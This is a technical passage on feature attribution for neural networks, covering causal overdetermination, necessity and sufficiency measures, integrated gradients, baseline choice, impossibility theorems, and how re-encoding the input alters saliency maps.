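When its inputs are restricted to 0 and 1, g is the logical "or". Philosophers have argued for decades about a case with the same structure. Lightning strikes a dry forest, an arsonist drops a lit match, and the forest burns down. The forest still burns if we prevent only the lightning or only the match, but it survives if we prevent both (*Graded Causation and Defaults*, 2013). Philosophers call this overdetermination, which in standard usage covers causes that contribute to an effect without being necessary for it, according to *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017). Andreas and Günther (2022) draw the case as a small network in which two neurons fire and each alone would make a third one fire.

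Overdetermination is awkward for the idea that a cause is whatever makes the difference. In David Lewis's 1973 theory, one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second. The fire depends on neither the lightning nor the match in this sense, so it seems to have no cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) reports that Lewis set such symmetrical cases aside because he thought people had no clear judgements about them.

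Later theories do give an answer, but not the same one. *Causes and Explanations* (2013), which has two arsonists instead of lightning and a match, allows us to suppose that the second match is unlit. The forest then burns only if the first match is lit, so the first match is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the second. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) has a stricter rule, under which we may hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. The lightning and the match are then a cause only as a pair, and each is part of that cause. *What caused what?* (2017) models the fire as a threshold unit with two inputs and concludes that one or the other is the cause, but that it is undetermined which.

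These theories agree on what happens when we prevent the lightning, the match or both, but disagree about which of those facts makes something a cause. For a network we can state the facts directly: neither input of g is individually necessary, each is sufficient, and the pair is jointly necessary.

A related case, preemption, shows a limit of intervening only on inputs. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle. Most people say that Suzy broke it, yet the bottle breaks if either of them throws, which is the same "or" as before. Halpern separates the two throwers by adding variables for whose rock hit the bottle. Similarly, two networks may return the same output for every input even though one uses x₁, with x₂ only as a backup, and the other combines them. Only interventions on their internal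 units would show the difference.

Redundancy also weakens the simplest version of the stricter view, which is to change one input at a time and observe the output. Applied to g at (1, 1), this test gives zero for both inputs, as the gradient does. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, raises the same problem for researchers who switch off a network's internal components one at a time. He expects them to miss a good deal, since engineers can remove many parts of a trained network without much loss, and some components take over when others stop working. Testing every combination would solve this fully, but there are far too many. As a compromise, he recommends also switching on components where they are normally off. This works well on g, since raising either x₁ or x₂ to 1 from (0, 0) takes the output from 0 to 1. For h, only x₁ has this effect.

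Mueller argues that missing even a few redundant components matters, because some kinds of information may be stored redundantly more often than others, so the omissions would be systematic. But he adds that in large networks several causes of one effect usually add up, so removing any one of them makes a measurable difference. When he wrote, nobody had found a group of components in a large language model that overdetermined its output in the way that x₁ and x₂ overdetermine g.

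### Measuring necessity and sufficiency

Several research groups have turned these ideas into numbers. Mothilal and Tan measure how necessary an input is by the probability that changing it alone changes the decision:

necessity of xⱼ = Pr(decision changes | xⱼ gets a new value, all other inputs stay the same)

Necessity is the probability that the decision changes when xⱼ takes new values from a stated range and the other inputs stay fixed. Sufficiency is the probability that the decision stays the same when xⱼ keeps its value and the other inputs vary. For example, suppose a model answers "yes" if 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5, and the input is (1, 1). If new values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the decision changes when x₁ falls below 0.89 with x₂ at 1, or when x₂ falls below 0.5 with x₁ at 1. The necessity scores are therefore 0.89 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. The gradient of the score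 is (0.45, 0.1), so a saliency map makes x₁ look four and a half times as important as x₂, although it is less than twice as necessary by this measure. The sufficiency scores are 0.5 for x₁ and 0.11 for x₂, a different ratio from the necessity scores.

On real data, they had a program try to change a model's decision by altering only one input, and counted how often it succeeded. They used this to check two popular explanation methods, LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs near the input, and SHAP, which averages an input's contribution over many combinations of the others. On a dataset of German credit applications with 20 inputs, altering any one of the three top-ranked inputs succeeded less than half the time, and often less than 30 percent of the time. Altering the inputs outside the top three almost always succeeded, but the comparison is uneven because all seventeen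 could change together. Higher-ranked inputs did tend to be more necessary than lower-ranked ones. Neither method is a gradient map, so the result bears on gradients only indirectly, by showing that even methods that try out sizeable changes can give top rank to inputs that are not individually necessary.

*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* starts from a set of cases, such as the original input with various parts replaced, and a condition c that each case may or may not meet:

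sufficiency of c for output y = Pr(output is y | c holds)

necessity of c for output y = Pr(c holds | output is y)

Watson and his co-authors compare these with the precision and recall of a rule that predicts y whenever c holds. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely. Function g returns 1 in three of them, and x₁ is 1 in two of those three, so the condition "x₁ = 1" has a necessity of 2/3 for g. Its necessity for h is 1. The condition "x₁ or x₂ is 1" has a necessity of 1 for g, which matches the joint necessity of the pair.

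This differs from Judea Pearl's probability of necessity, which is the probability that the effect would disappear without the cause, given a case where both are present. For x₁ in g at (1, 1) that probability is 0. Watson and his co-authors can also express Pearl's quantity in their framework, as the sufficiency of removing the cause for getting the other output. In one of their tests, a network that classifies film reviews wrongly labelled the text "read book forget movie" as positive. Replacing any one of "read", "forget" or "movie" with the neutral word "plate" made the answer negative, so each of the three words was individually necessary for the mistake. Such a search goes through every subset of the inputs, which is possible for four words but not for the pixels of a photograph, unless someone first groups them into a few larger pieces.

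Two papers from 2024 combine necessity and sufficiency in a single score. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* measures how far a set of inputs S falls short of each. Let f(S) be the output when the inputs in S keep their values and all others take reference values. Then

shortfall in sufficiency = |f(all inputs) − f(S)|

shortfall in necessity = |f(all inputs except S) − f(no inputs)|

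A set that meets a definition fully has a shortfall of 0. With 0 as the reference value, the two functions from before give these results at (1, 1):

| Set S | g: shortfall in sufficiency | g: shortfall in necessity | h: shortfall in sufficiency | h: shortfall in necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The combined score is a weighted average of the two shortfalls, and 0 is best. With equal weights, x₁ scores 0.5 for g and 0 for h. The smallest set with a perfect score is {x₁, x₂} for g and {x₁} for h, so the measure distinguishes two functions with identical gradients. The table also shows that sufficiency alone is not enough, because a search for the smallest sufficient set in g would return x₁ or x₂ without showing that the other input is also sufficient.

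Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test*, give an example in which replacing inputs at the point of interest doesn't show which ones the model uses. Their model returns 1 if x₁ − x₂ is greater than 1, and otherwise 0. At (1, 1, 1) it returns 0, and it still returns 0 when any combination of the inputs is set to 0. Every input therefore gets a score of zero, although the model uses x₁ and x₂ and ignores x₃. To tell them apart, the researchers also perturb other points in the surrounding region. At (1.1, 0, 1), for example, the model returns 1, and setting x₁ to 0 changes the output, while changing x₃ has no effect there or at any other point.

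Let A be the event that someone perturbs a given set of inputs, and B the event that the prediction changes noticeably. Their score is

PN × Pr(A and B) + PS × Pr(neither A nor B)

PN is the probability that, given that A and B both happened, the prediction would have stayed the same without the perturbation. PS is the probability that, given that neither happened, perturbing the set would have changed the prediction. The method chooses the size of the region and the cut-off for a noticeable change to maximize the score. This gives x₁ a positive score, which x₃ can never get. x₁ is still not necessary relative to 0 at (1, 1, 1) itself, and the positive score means that it matters for similar inputs.

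### The reply that a gradient is a local claim

Defenders of gradients can accept every one of these examples. A partial derivative is by definition a rate of change at a point, they reply, and nobody should fault it for being silent about distant points. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) treats the derivative as the limiting case of a comparison with a reference value x⁰:

[f(x) − f(x⁰)] / (x − x⁰)

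For the saturating function 1 − exp(−5x) at x = 1, this ratio is 0.99 if x⁰ is 0, 0.15 if x⁰ is 0.5, and 0.044 if x⁰ is 0.9. As x⁰ approaches 1, the ratio approaches the gradient, 0.034. All four numbers are correct, and each describes a different replacement.

The reply is mathematically correct, and it justifies one inference from a gradient to necessity. If the partial derivative with respect to an input is not zero, some sufficiently small change to that input changes the output. The input is therefore necessary for the exact score, relative to at least one nearby value, even in the case of the ripple.

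In return, defenders give up most of what people want from a saliency map. A zero derivative is no evidence that the network can do without an input, as h shows. Nor is a large derivative evidence that the decision, as opposed to the score, depends on the input, or that the score would change much if the input were absent. Someone who reads a bright region as the part of the photograph that the network needed is making a claim about what would happen if that region were blank or otherwise different, whereas a local claim covers only small changes to the input.

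A gradient would predict the effect of replacing an input if the output changed at a nearly constant rate between the original value and the replacement, as it does in a linear network. The close match between gradients and measured effects in the El Niño network suggests that this can also be approximately true of networks that aren't linear. But researchers found that match by changing the inputs and running the network, so the evidence for necessity came from interventions. Interventions require replacement values, which create other difficulties.

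Gradients can still save work by suggesting which interventions to try. In a DNA sequence of 600 letters, testing every single-letter substitution at the three positions with the largest gradients takes 9 runs instead of 1,800. This search can confirm that a position with a large gradient is necessary, but it will never test an input whose gradient is zero, such as x₁ in h.

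## The view that gradients need a reference point

One response to saturation is to collect gradients along the whole path from a replacement value to the input, instead of only at the input. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue that attribution needs this replacement value, or baseline, to stand for absence, because people who blame an outcome on a cause compare it with what would have happened without the cause. For photographs, they use a black image as the baseline.

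On this view, even the plain gradient has a baseline, a slightly altered copy of the input, but that baseline is too close to the input to be useful. The same researchers give an example on The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, using a photograph of a fireboat that the Inception network labelled correctly with a probability of 0.999961. Gradient times input, summed over all the pixels, came to only 0.000046. When they dimmed the photograph towards black, the probability stayed nearly flat until the brightness fell to about a fifth of its original value. Most of the change happened below that level, where the pixels of the boat and its spout of water mattered most.

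### Integrated gradients

Let f be the output, x the input and x′ the baseline. The integrated gradient for input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The method takes the derivative at the baseline when α = 0, at the input when α = 1, and at a blend of the two in between. With a black baseline, the blend is a dimmed copy of the photograph. The method averages these derivatives and multiplies the average by the difference between input i and its baseline value. In practice, a program sums the gradients at 20 to 300 evenly spaced points, so the map takes 20 to 300 times as much computation as a plain gradient map.

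Sundararajan and his co-authors use the one-input function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 its slope is zero, so a plain gradient gives the input an attribution of zero. On the path from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average slope, 0.5, by the distance, 2, gives 1, which is how far the output falls when the input changes from 2 to 0. The same method corrects the attribution for the earlier saturated function, 1 − exp(−5x).

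With one input, the integral of the slope from x′ to x is always f(x) − f(x′), so the attribution equals the effect of setting that input to its baseline value. If a function is a sum of single-input functions, however curved, each input's attribution likewise equals the effect of setting that input alone to its baseline. Integrated gradients therefore measure individual necessity exactly for such functions, but they can fail to do so when the effect of one input depends on another.

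### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues defend the method with axioms, properties that any good attribution should have. They took this approach because, in every experiment they could think of, an odd result could have come from the attribution method, the network or the unnatural images in the test.

Completeness means that the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. Sensitivity has two parts. First, if the input and the baseline differ in only one coordinate and the outputs differ, that coordinate must get a nonzero attribution. Second, if the function ignores a coordinate, that coordinate must get zero. Plain gradients violate the first part wherever the output has levelled off. Any complete method satisfies the first part, because the single differing coordinate has to account for the whole difference in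 output.

Implementation invariance means that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions, whatever their internal layers look like. DeepLIFT lacks this property. Consider two small networks:

p(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

q(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks p and q give the same output for every input, so every intervention on the inputs has the same effect on both. A score meant to show which inputs are necessary should therefore be the same for p and q. At (3, 1), with baseline (0, 0), DeepLIFT gives the inputs scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in p but 2 and −1 in q. Integrated gradients give 1.5 and −0.5 in both.

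The original paper also presented integrated gradients as the only method of its kind that treats interchangeable inputs alike, but other researchers found counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, repaired the uniqueness claim by adding axioms. One of these rules out negative attributions when moving inputs from the baseline towards their actual values never lowers the output. They also note that the method is sometimes undefined. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the partial derivatives do not exist anywhere on the path.

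For causal necessity, what the axioms express matters more than whether only one method satisfies them. They describe a fair way to divide a total. Integrated gradients are a version of the Aumann–Shapley method, which economists use to divide the cost of a joint project among its participants. A participant's share need not equal the amount saved by leaving that participant out. Likewise, an input's attribution need not equal the change in the network's output when that input alone is set to its reference value.

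### Equal shares, different necessity

Four functions show the difference. All of them return 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

| Function | Input gradient at (1, 1) | Integrated gradients | Drop when x₁ becomes 0 | Drop when x₂ becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, x₁ + x₂) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁x₂ | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 |
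| min(1, 2x₁) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

For min(1, x₁ + x₂), both derivatives are 1 on the first half of the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and 0 on the second, so each input gets an attribution of 0.5. Each input also gets 0.5 for the average (x₁ + x₂)/2, where both derivatives are 0.5 throughout, and for the product x₁x₂. Yet removing one input leaves the first function's output at 1, halves the average and reduces the product to 0. Inputs can therefore receive the same attributions whether removing one of them has no effect on the output, reduces it or eliminates it.

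A better path or a finer sum would not help. The two inputs are interchangeable in the first three functions, and completeness requires their shares to add up to 1, so any complete method that treats the inputs alike must give each 0.5. SHAP also gives each input 0.5 with the same baseline.

The plain gradient happens to match the effects of single removals in the first three rows but not in the last, where integrated gradients do match them. The functions in the first and last rows have the same gradient at (1, 1), so no gradient taken there could distinguish them. Integrated gradients can, because the path passes through inputs where the functions differ.

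An input can also have an attribution of zero and still be necessary. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), x₁ is the smaller input all along the straight path, so integrated gradients assign the whole output to x₁ and nothing to x₂. Yet setting x₂ to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0. The Shapley method, on which SHAP is based, gives each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either result somewhat subjective, but here each input is individually necessary relative to 0, which supports the Shapley result. SHAP can fail too. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples in which an input's SHAP score is 0 even though fixing that input alone is enough to keep the output the same.

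If the attributions sum to a nonzero value, replacing all the inputs with the baseline changes the output, so the inputs are jointly necessary relative to that baseline. The individual attributions divide this joint effect among the inputs, and Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs.

### Choosing the baseline

Any claim of necessity needs a replacement value, so a change in attributions when the baseline changes is not in itself a defect. Higgs and colleagues count an explicit baseline as an advantage because it makes clear which question is being answered. With a black baseline, for example, a pixel that is already black always gets an attribution of zero, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. That is correct for the effect of replacing the pixel with black, but it doesn't much help someone who wants to know whether the network recognised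 a black cat by its fur.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the network's score is near zero, so that the attributions add up to roughly the score for the input. They say the baseline should also contain no signal, because a photograph of a microscope with a tiny, carefully designed change can have a score of zero for "elephant", and features of that photograph would then show up in the attributions. A black image and an image of random noise both qualify, but they suggest that black may give cleaner pictures of edges. For text, they replace each word's numerical code with a list of zeros. No real word has this code, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words codes close to zero.

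A neutral baseline is harder to find in other fields. Higgs and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of convection, with the system's average state as the baseline. All three variables got little importance near the centre of the system's range, as expected, since the input there barely differs from the baseline. They warn that in systems with many variables the average state may never occur. A network trained on real states may then behave arbitrarily at the baseline, which would affect the attributions.

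Several methods are meant to make the choice of baseline less arbitrary. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a variant of integrated gradients, describes Expected Gradients, which averages attributions over many baselines, typically drawn from the data. It also reports a proposal to define "no information" as the state in which the network's output is as uncertain as possible. Averaging makes the result depend less on any single baseline, but it compares the input with a typical input instead of with an absence of information, and someone still has to choose the distribution of baselines.

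The choice of baseline has large practical effects. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a test on 500 photographs using the score DiffID, which is higher when restoring the top-ranked pixels raises the network's output quickly and deleting them lowers it quickly. Integrated gradients scored 0.16 with an image of zeros as the baseline, 0.27 with the average colour and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the photograph. The paper's own method, which follows a different path from the baseline to the input, stayed between 0.31 and 0.35. With some baselines, merely adding a constant to every pixel value can also change the map. Sarpong and Commey therefore ask researchers to report the baseline as part of the result.

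### What complete and linear attributions cannot show

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked what someone who sees only an attribution can infer about the network's behaviour near an input. A loan applicant, for instance, may want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the predicted chance of approval. The researchers treat this as a test between two hypotheses about the model. The test's specificity is how reliably it accepts the first hypothesis when that one is true, and its sensitivity is how reliably it rejects it when the second is true, both for the worst model in the class. A person who ignores the attribution and flips a coin achieves

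specificity + sensitivity = 1

They prove that no test based on a complete and linear attribution can exceed 1. Completeness here allows the baseline to be a distribution, in which case the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over that distribution. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of functions of single inputs, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

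Two further conditions apply. Part of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood in question, as a black image usually does. The class of models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it, as ReLU networks of moderate size are.

The proof builds models that behave differently near the input but get the same attribution. Take a single input x = 1, a baseline of 0 and a neighbourhood from 0.9 to 1.1. One model outputs 1 at x = 0, falls to 0.9 at x = 0.9, and then rises through 1 at x = 1. Another also outputs 1 at x = 0, but rises to 1.1 at x = 0.9 and then falls through 1 at x = 1. Both output 1 at the input and the baseline, so by completeness both get an attribution of 0, although slightly increasing x raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Conversely, if the first model outputs −4 at the baseline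 instead of 1, its attribution becomes 5 without any change in its behaviour near the input. Bilodeau and his co-authors show that the models can always be adjusted outside the neighbourhood in this way to produce any attribution.

In this example an attribution of 0 is still correct for one intervention, because setting x to 0 leaves the output at 1. The theorem shows that the attribution is unreliable for replacements close to the input, even in a function of one variable. The functions in the table show a separate failure. Their inputs interact, so the attributions are misleading even about replacement by the baseline.

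The raw gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not directly cover it. The gradients of the two models at x = 1 are 1 and −1, which correctly shows the difference. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably shows whether an output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes, while complete and linear methods can do no better than guessing.

A worst-case theorem may not describe trained networks, so they also trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They varied single inputs by up to 10 percent of their range in either direction, then checked whether attributions could predict which direction raised the output and which inputs moved it unusually far. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method they tried, including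 those the theorem doesn't cover, was about as good as guessing.

### Correlated inputs and retrained models

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a different result, about rankings of correlated inputs across many equally good models. They ask for a ranking that is faithful, stable and complete. A faithful ranking orders inputs by their importance in the model. A stable ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce. A complete ranking, in their paper, is one that ranks every pair of inputs, not one whose attributions add up to anything.

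Suppose one trained model relies more on income and another more on the ratio of debt to income. A complete ranking must put one of these inputs above the other, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models, so a ranking that is complete and stable is unfaithful to one of the models. The argument requires only that two such models exist, which the researchers call the Rashomon property. They show that this should be expected when inputs are correlated and the training procedure has no built-in preference between them. Importance rankings were unstable in 68 percent of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

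This result does not imply that an attribution is wrong about any particular network. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the data, and one network returns x₁ while another returns x₂. Both predict equally well, but x₁ is necessary only for the first and x₂ only for the second, so faithful rankings should differ. Caraker and his co-authors recommend averaging importance over many retrained models and reporting a tie. The tie fairly summarizes the models as a group, but it is wrong about both of these networks.

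They also wrongly say that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. Integrated gradients have both properties, and the theorem concerns what attributions with both fail to reveal.

### Restricted models and additional queries

Defenders of attribution can reply that the impossibility theorems assume very little about the model. For a linear model, integrated gradients and SHAP recover the effect of any change to an input. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, extend this to models that are nearly linear. They prove that, for smooth functions, any complete, sensitive and linear method gives

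gradient × (input − baseline) + remainder

If the attributions also change only moderately when the function changes slightly, the remainder is small wherever the function has little curvature. But the bound grows with the number of inputs, so it may be loose for photographs. The two researchers themselves consider the axioms too restrictive, because the axioms force so many methods to resemble gradient times input.

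*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) works out which restrictions on the function class are enough to make an explanation informative, meaning that it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the original prediction left open. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative when their depth is limited. Plain gradients are uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions, because such a function can bend sharply at x to have any gradient there without changing its outputs at any finite set of other points. They become informative if the gradient is bounded and cannot change faster than a known rate, the same kind of limit that controls the error of the first-order estimate. This is consistent with the success of gradients in Bilodeau's setting, since the faster the gradient varies, the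 smaller a change must be for the gradient to describe its effect.

Collecting explanations for more inputs doesn't remove the need for such a limit on the function class. Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of gradients remains uninformative when the class is unrestricted. Readers of a saliency map also have to know the limit, which the map alone does not provide.

The other way around the theorems is to run the model more often. Bilodeau and colleagues consider models whose output changes by at most L per unit of input, and ask whether varying one input over a range of width δ ever moves the output by at least ε. Their test tries n random values in the range. It never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

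1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs detect the effect 92 percent of the time. For ten inputs that can vary together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the researchers estimate that a detection rate above 90 percent requires about 20,000 runs, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

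## How re-encoding the input changes a saliency map

Gradients and attributions score the numbers a network receives, and engineers choose how to encode the input as numbers partly for convenience. They can record a height in metres or centimetres, and a pixel's brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255. A short calculation shows how changing the encoding affects the saliency map.

### The transformation rule

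Suppose an engineer replaces the input x with z = Ax, where A is an invertible matrix. To keep the predictions the same, the new network F has to undo the change and then do what the old network f did:

F(z) = f(A⁻¹z)

If the first layer of f computes Wx + b, the engineer only has to replace the weights W with WA⁻¹.

A small change d in x appears as a change Ad in z. These are two descriptions of the same change, so they must have the same effect on the output:

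∇f · d = ∇F · (Ad) = (Aᵀ∇F) · d

Since this holds for every small d, ∇f equals Aᵀ∇F, and therefore

∇F = (A⁻¹)ᵀ ∇f

When an invertible matrix A re-encodes the input, the new gradient is the inverse transpose of A times the old one. Roughly, re-encoding an input with larger numbers makes its gradient smaller. For a nonlinear re-encoding, such as a logarithm, A is the matrix of the re-encoding's partial derivatives at that input. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule to compute saliency maps over wavelets instead of pixels. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) points out that re-encoding a network's parameters, rather than its input, leaves the input gradient unchanged.

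The simplest re-encoding is a shift, which adds a constant to each input. A change of 0.1 in the old input is still a change of 0.1 in the new one, so A is the identity matrix and the gradient stays the same. Swapping black and white, which replaces each pixel x with 1 − x, reverses the sign of every partial derivative, but the usual map of absolute values doesn't change.

Changing an input's units can reorder a saliency map. Suppose a network computes a health score from height and weight, with a slope of 2 per metre and 0.1 per kilogram, so height ranks first. If the engineer switches to centimetres and divides the first layer's height weights by 100, the slope for height becomes 0.02 per centimetre, and weight ranks first. The network's response to height is unchanged, since an extra 10 centimetres raises the score by 0.2 in both versions.

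A re-encoding can also mix the inputs. The function x₁ + x₂ has gradient (1, 1). If the new coordinates are the sum s = x₁ + x₂ and the difference t = x₁ − x₂, the same function is s, and its gradient is (1, 0). Mixing can also change the slope for an input that stays in the encoding. The function x₁ has gradient (1, 0), so x₂ has a slope of zero. In the coordinates s and x₂, the same function is s − x₂, and x₂ has a slope of −1. The values of x₂ haven't changed, but its slope has, because a partial derivative holds the other coordinates fixed. When x₂ rises and s is fixed, x₁ has to fall.

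For positive inputs, taking logarithms has a neat result. If u = ln x, then

∂f/∂u = x × ∂f/∂x

so the plain gradient in logarithmic coordinates is gradient times input in the original ones. For the earlier score 4x₁ + x₂ at the input (0.1, 5), taking logarithms changes the gradient from (4, 1) to (0.4, 5) and reverses the ranking. The new slopes describe the effect of raising an input by a given percentage, while the old ones describe the effect of raising it by a given amount.

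Photographs raise the same issue, even though every pixel has the same unit. Switching from a 0–1 scale to a 0–255 scale divides every slope by 255 and leaves the ranking intact. But converting the stored values to light intensity can change the ranking, because ordinary image files store roughly the square root of the intensity. If v is the stored value and v² the intensity, the slope per unit of light is the slope per unit of v, divided by 2v. If two pixels with stored values of 0.9 and 0.1 both have a slope of 1 per unit of v, their slopes per unit of light are about 0.56 and 5. The two pixels have equal saliency on the first map, but the darker one has nine times as much on the second.

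### Why ranking slopes requires a metric

The slopes for height and weight, 2 per metre and 0.1 per kilogram, can't be compared directly because they have different units. To rank them, we have to decide which change in weight counts as equal in size to a one-metre change in height. A rule that assigns a size to every possible change is called a metric.

Plotting the raw slopes also amounts to choosing a metric, one that treats a step of 1 as the same size in every coordinate. Another option is to compare how much a typical change in each input moves the score. If the standard deviation is 0.1 metres for height and 15 kilograms for weight, a typical change in height moves the score by 0.2 and a typical change in weight moves it by 1.5. Measuring height in centimetres leaves these figures the same, because the standard deviation rises to 10 and the slope falls to 0.02. Researchers who standardise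 their data before training use this metric, often without meaning to choose one.

*Practical Riemannian Neural Networks* (Marceau-Caron and Ollivier, 2016) explains the underlying mathematics in the context of training. The partial derivatives together form a linear function, the differential, which takes a proposed change and returns its effect on the output. Turning the differential into a direction of steepest increase requires an inner product, which defines lengths and angles. *Modular Duality in Deep Learning* (2024) makes the same distinction for a network's weights, subtracting a gradient only after a chosen norm has converted it into a change of weights. The differential and the direction are easy to confuse because both are lists of n numbers.

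With a metric G, written as a matrix, the direction of steepest increase is G⁻¹ times the list of partial derivatives. Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2018), in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function*, illustrate this with a hiking map. On an accurate map, the steepest route crosses the contour lines at right angles. On a sheared copy, the same rule gives a different route. Real distances on the mountain determine which map is right, but there is no such standard for comparing variables with different units, such as kilograms and metres. Dividing each variable by its mean or maximum removes the units, but Surace and colleagues note that this only replaces one arbitrary choice with another.

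The predicted effect of a given small change doesn't depend on the metric or the encoding, which is why the extra 10 centimetres added 0.2 to the health score in both versions. The rule for the new gradient follows from this fact. A slope of zero for one input stays zero under any smooth re-encoding that treats each input separately. If the whole gradient is zero, it stays zero even when the re-encoding mixes inputs, because multiplying a list of zeros by a matrix gives zeros. The function min(1, x₁ + x₂) therefore has a zero gradient at (1, 1) in every smooth representation of its inputs. Re-encoding can reorder a saliency map, but it can't recover information that saturation has removed from the gradient at that point.

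### The shifted-digits experiments

The best-known experiments on re-encoding concern shifts of the input. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) proposed that if a transformation of the input does not change what the model does, it should not change the saliency map either. They call this requirement input invariance.

To test this, they needed two networks that differed only in their encoding. Training a second network on shifted data would not have guaranteed that. Marceau-Caron and Ollivier swapped black and white in pictures of handwritten digits and found that ordinary training could then perform differently, even though a matching set of weights exists for either encoding. Kindermans and colleagues instead built the second network from the first. A unit in the first layer computes wᵀx + b. If every input shifts by m, the unit gives the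 same result as before with a new bias:

new b = b − wᵀm

For instance, a unit with weight 3 and bias 1 turns an input of 0.4 into 2.2. Shifting the input by −1 gives −0.6, and with the bias corrected to 4, the unit still returns 2.2. The later layers receive the same values, so the two networks have identical outputs and input gradients.

The first network had three layers of 1,024 ReLUs and was trained to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The second took the same images with pixel values from −1 to 0. Both networks classified 98.3 percent of the digits correctly.

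The researchers then compared the maps from the two networks. Raw gradients, guided backpropagation and PatternNet, which estimates which input patterns excite each unit, each gave identical maps for both networks. Gradient times input gave different maps. Integrated gradients gave identical maps when the baseline was an image filled with the smallest pixel value in the data, which is black in both encodings, but different maps when the baseline was an image of zeros.

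The encodings explain these differences. MNIST digits are white strokes on a black background. In the first encoding the background is 0, so gradient times input can give nonzero scores only to the strokes. In the second, the strokes are close to 0 and the background is −1, so the background gets nearly all the scores. An image of zeros is black in the first encoding and white in the second.

The result for deep Taylor decomposition, which propagates the output back through the layers relative to a reference point for each unit, also depended on the reference. The method failed with a reference of zero but passed with PatternAttribution, which derives the reference from how the inputs vary together in the data, because adding a constant doesn't change that variation. SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of a picture, passed or failed along with the method used to produce those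 maps.

In a second experiment, the shift varied from pixel to pixel and formed a checkerboard. Integrated gradients failed with every baseline the researchers tried, including the black one, and the checkerboard was visible in the maps. A uniform image of the smallest pixel value no longer represented black, because the new encoding turns a black picture into the checkerboard.

Finally, they planted a hand-drawn cat in the explanation of a digit. For gradient times input, the required shift is easy to work out. To give a pixel with value x and slope g the score s, the shifted pixel must equal s/g, so

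m = s/g − x

A pixel with value 0.2 and slope 0.5, for example, needs a shift of 0.2 to get a score of 0.2, because (0.2 + 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.2. The researchers limited the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 to keep the digit visible. The cat appeared in the maps from gradient times input, from integrated gradients with either baseline, and from Deep Taylor decomposition with a zero reference. PatternAttribution's map again did not change.

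Raw gradients passed the test in this work. A constant shift doesn't change the gradient, so it can't make a cat appear in a raw gradient map. But people often cite the work as evidence that saliency maps in general are unreliable, and readers can easily conclude that plain gradients failed too. Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* correctly says that the gradient is the same for both networks, but then reports that the explanations changed and lists the plain gradient among the methods examined.

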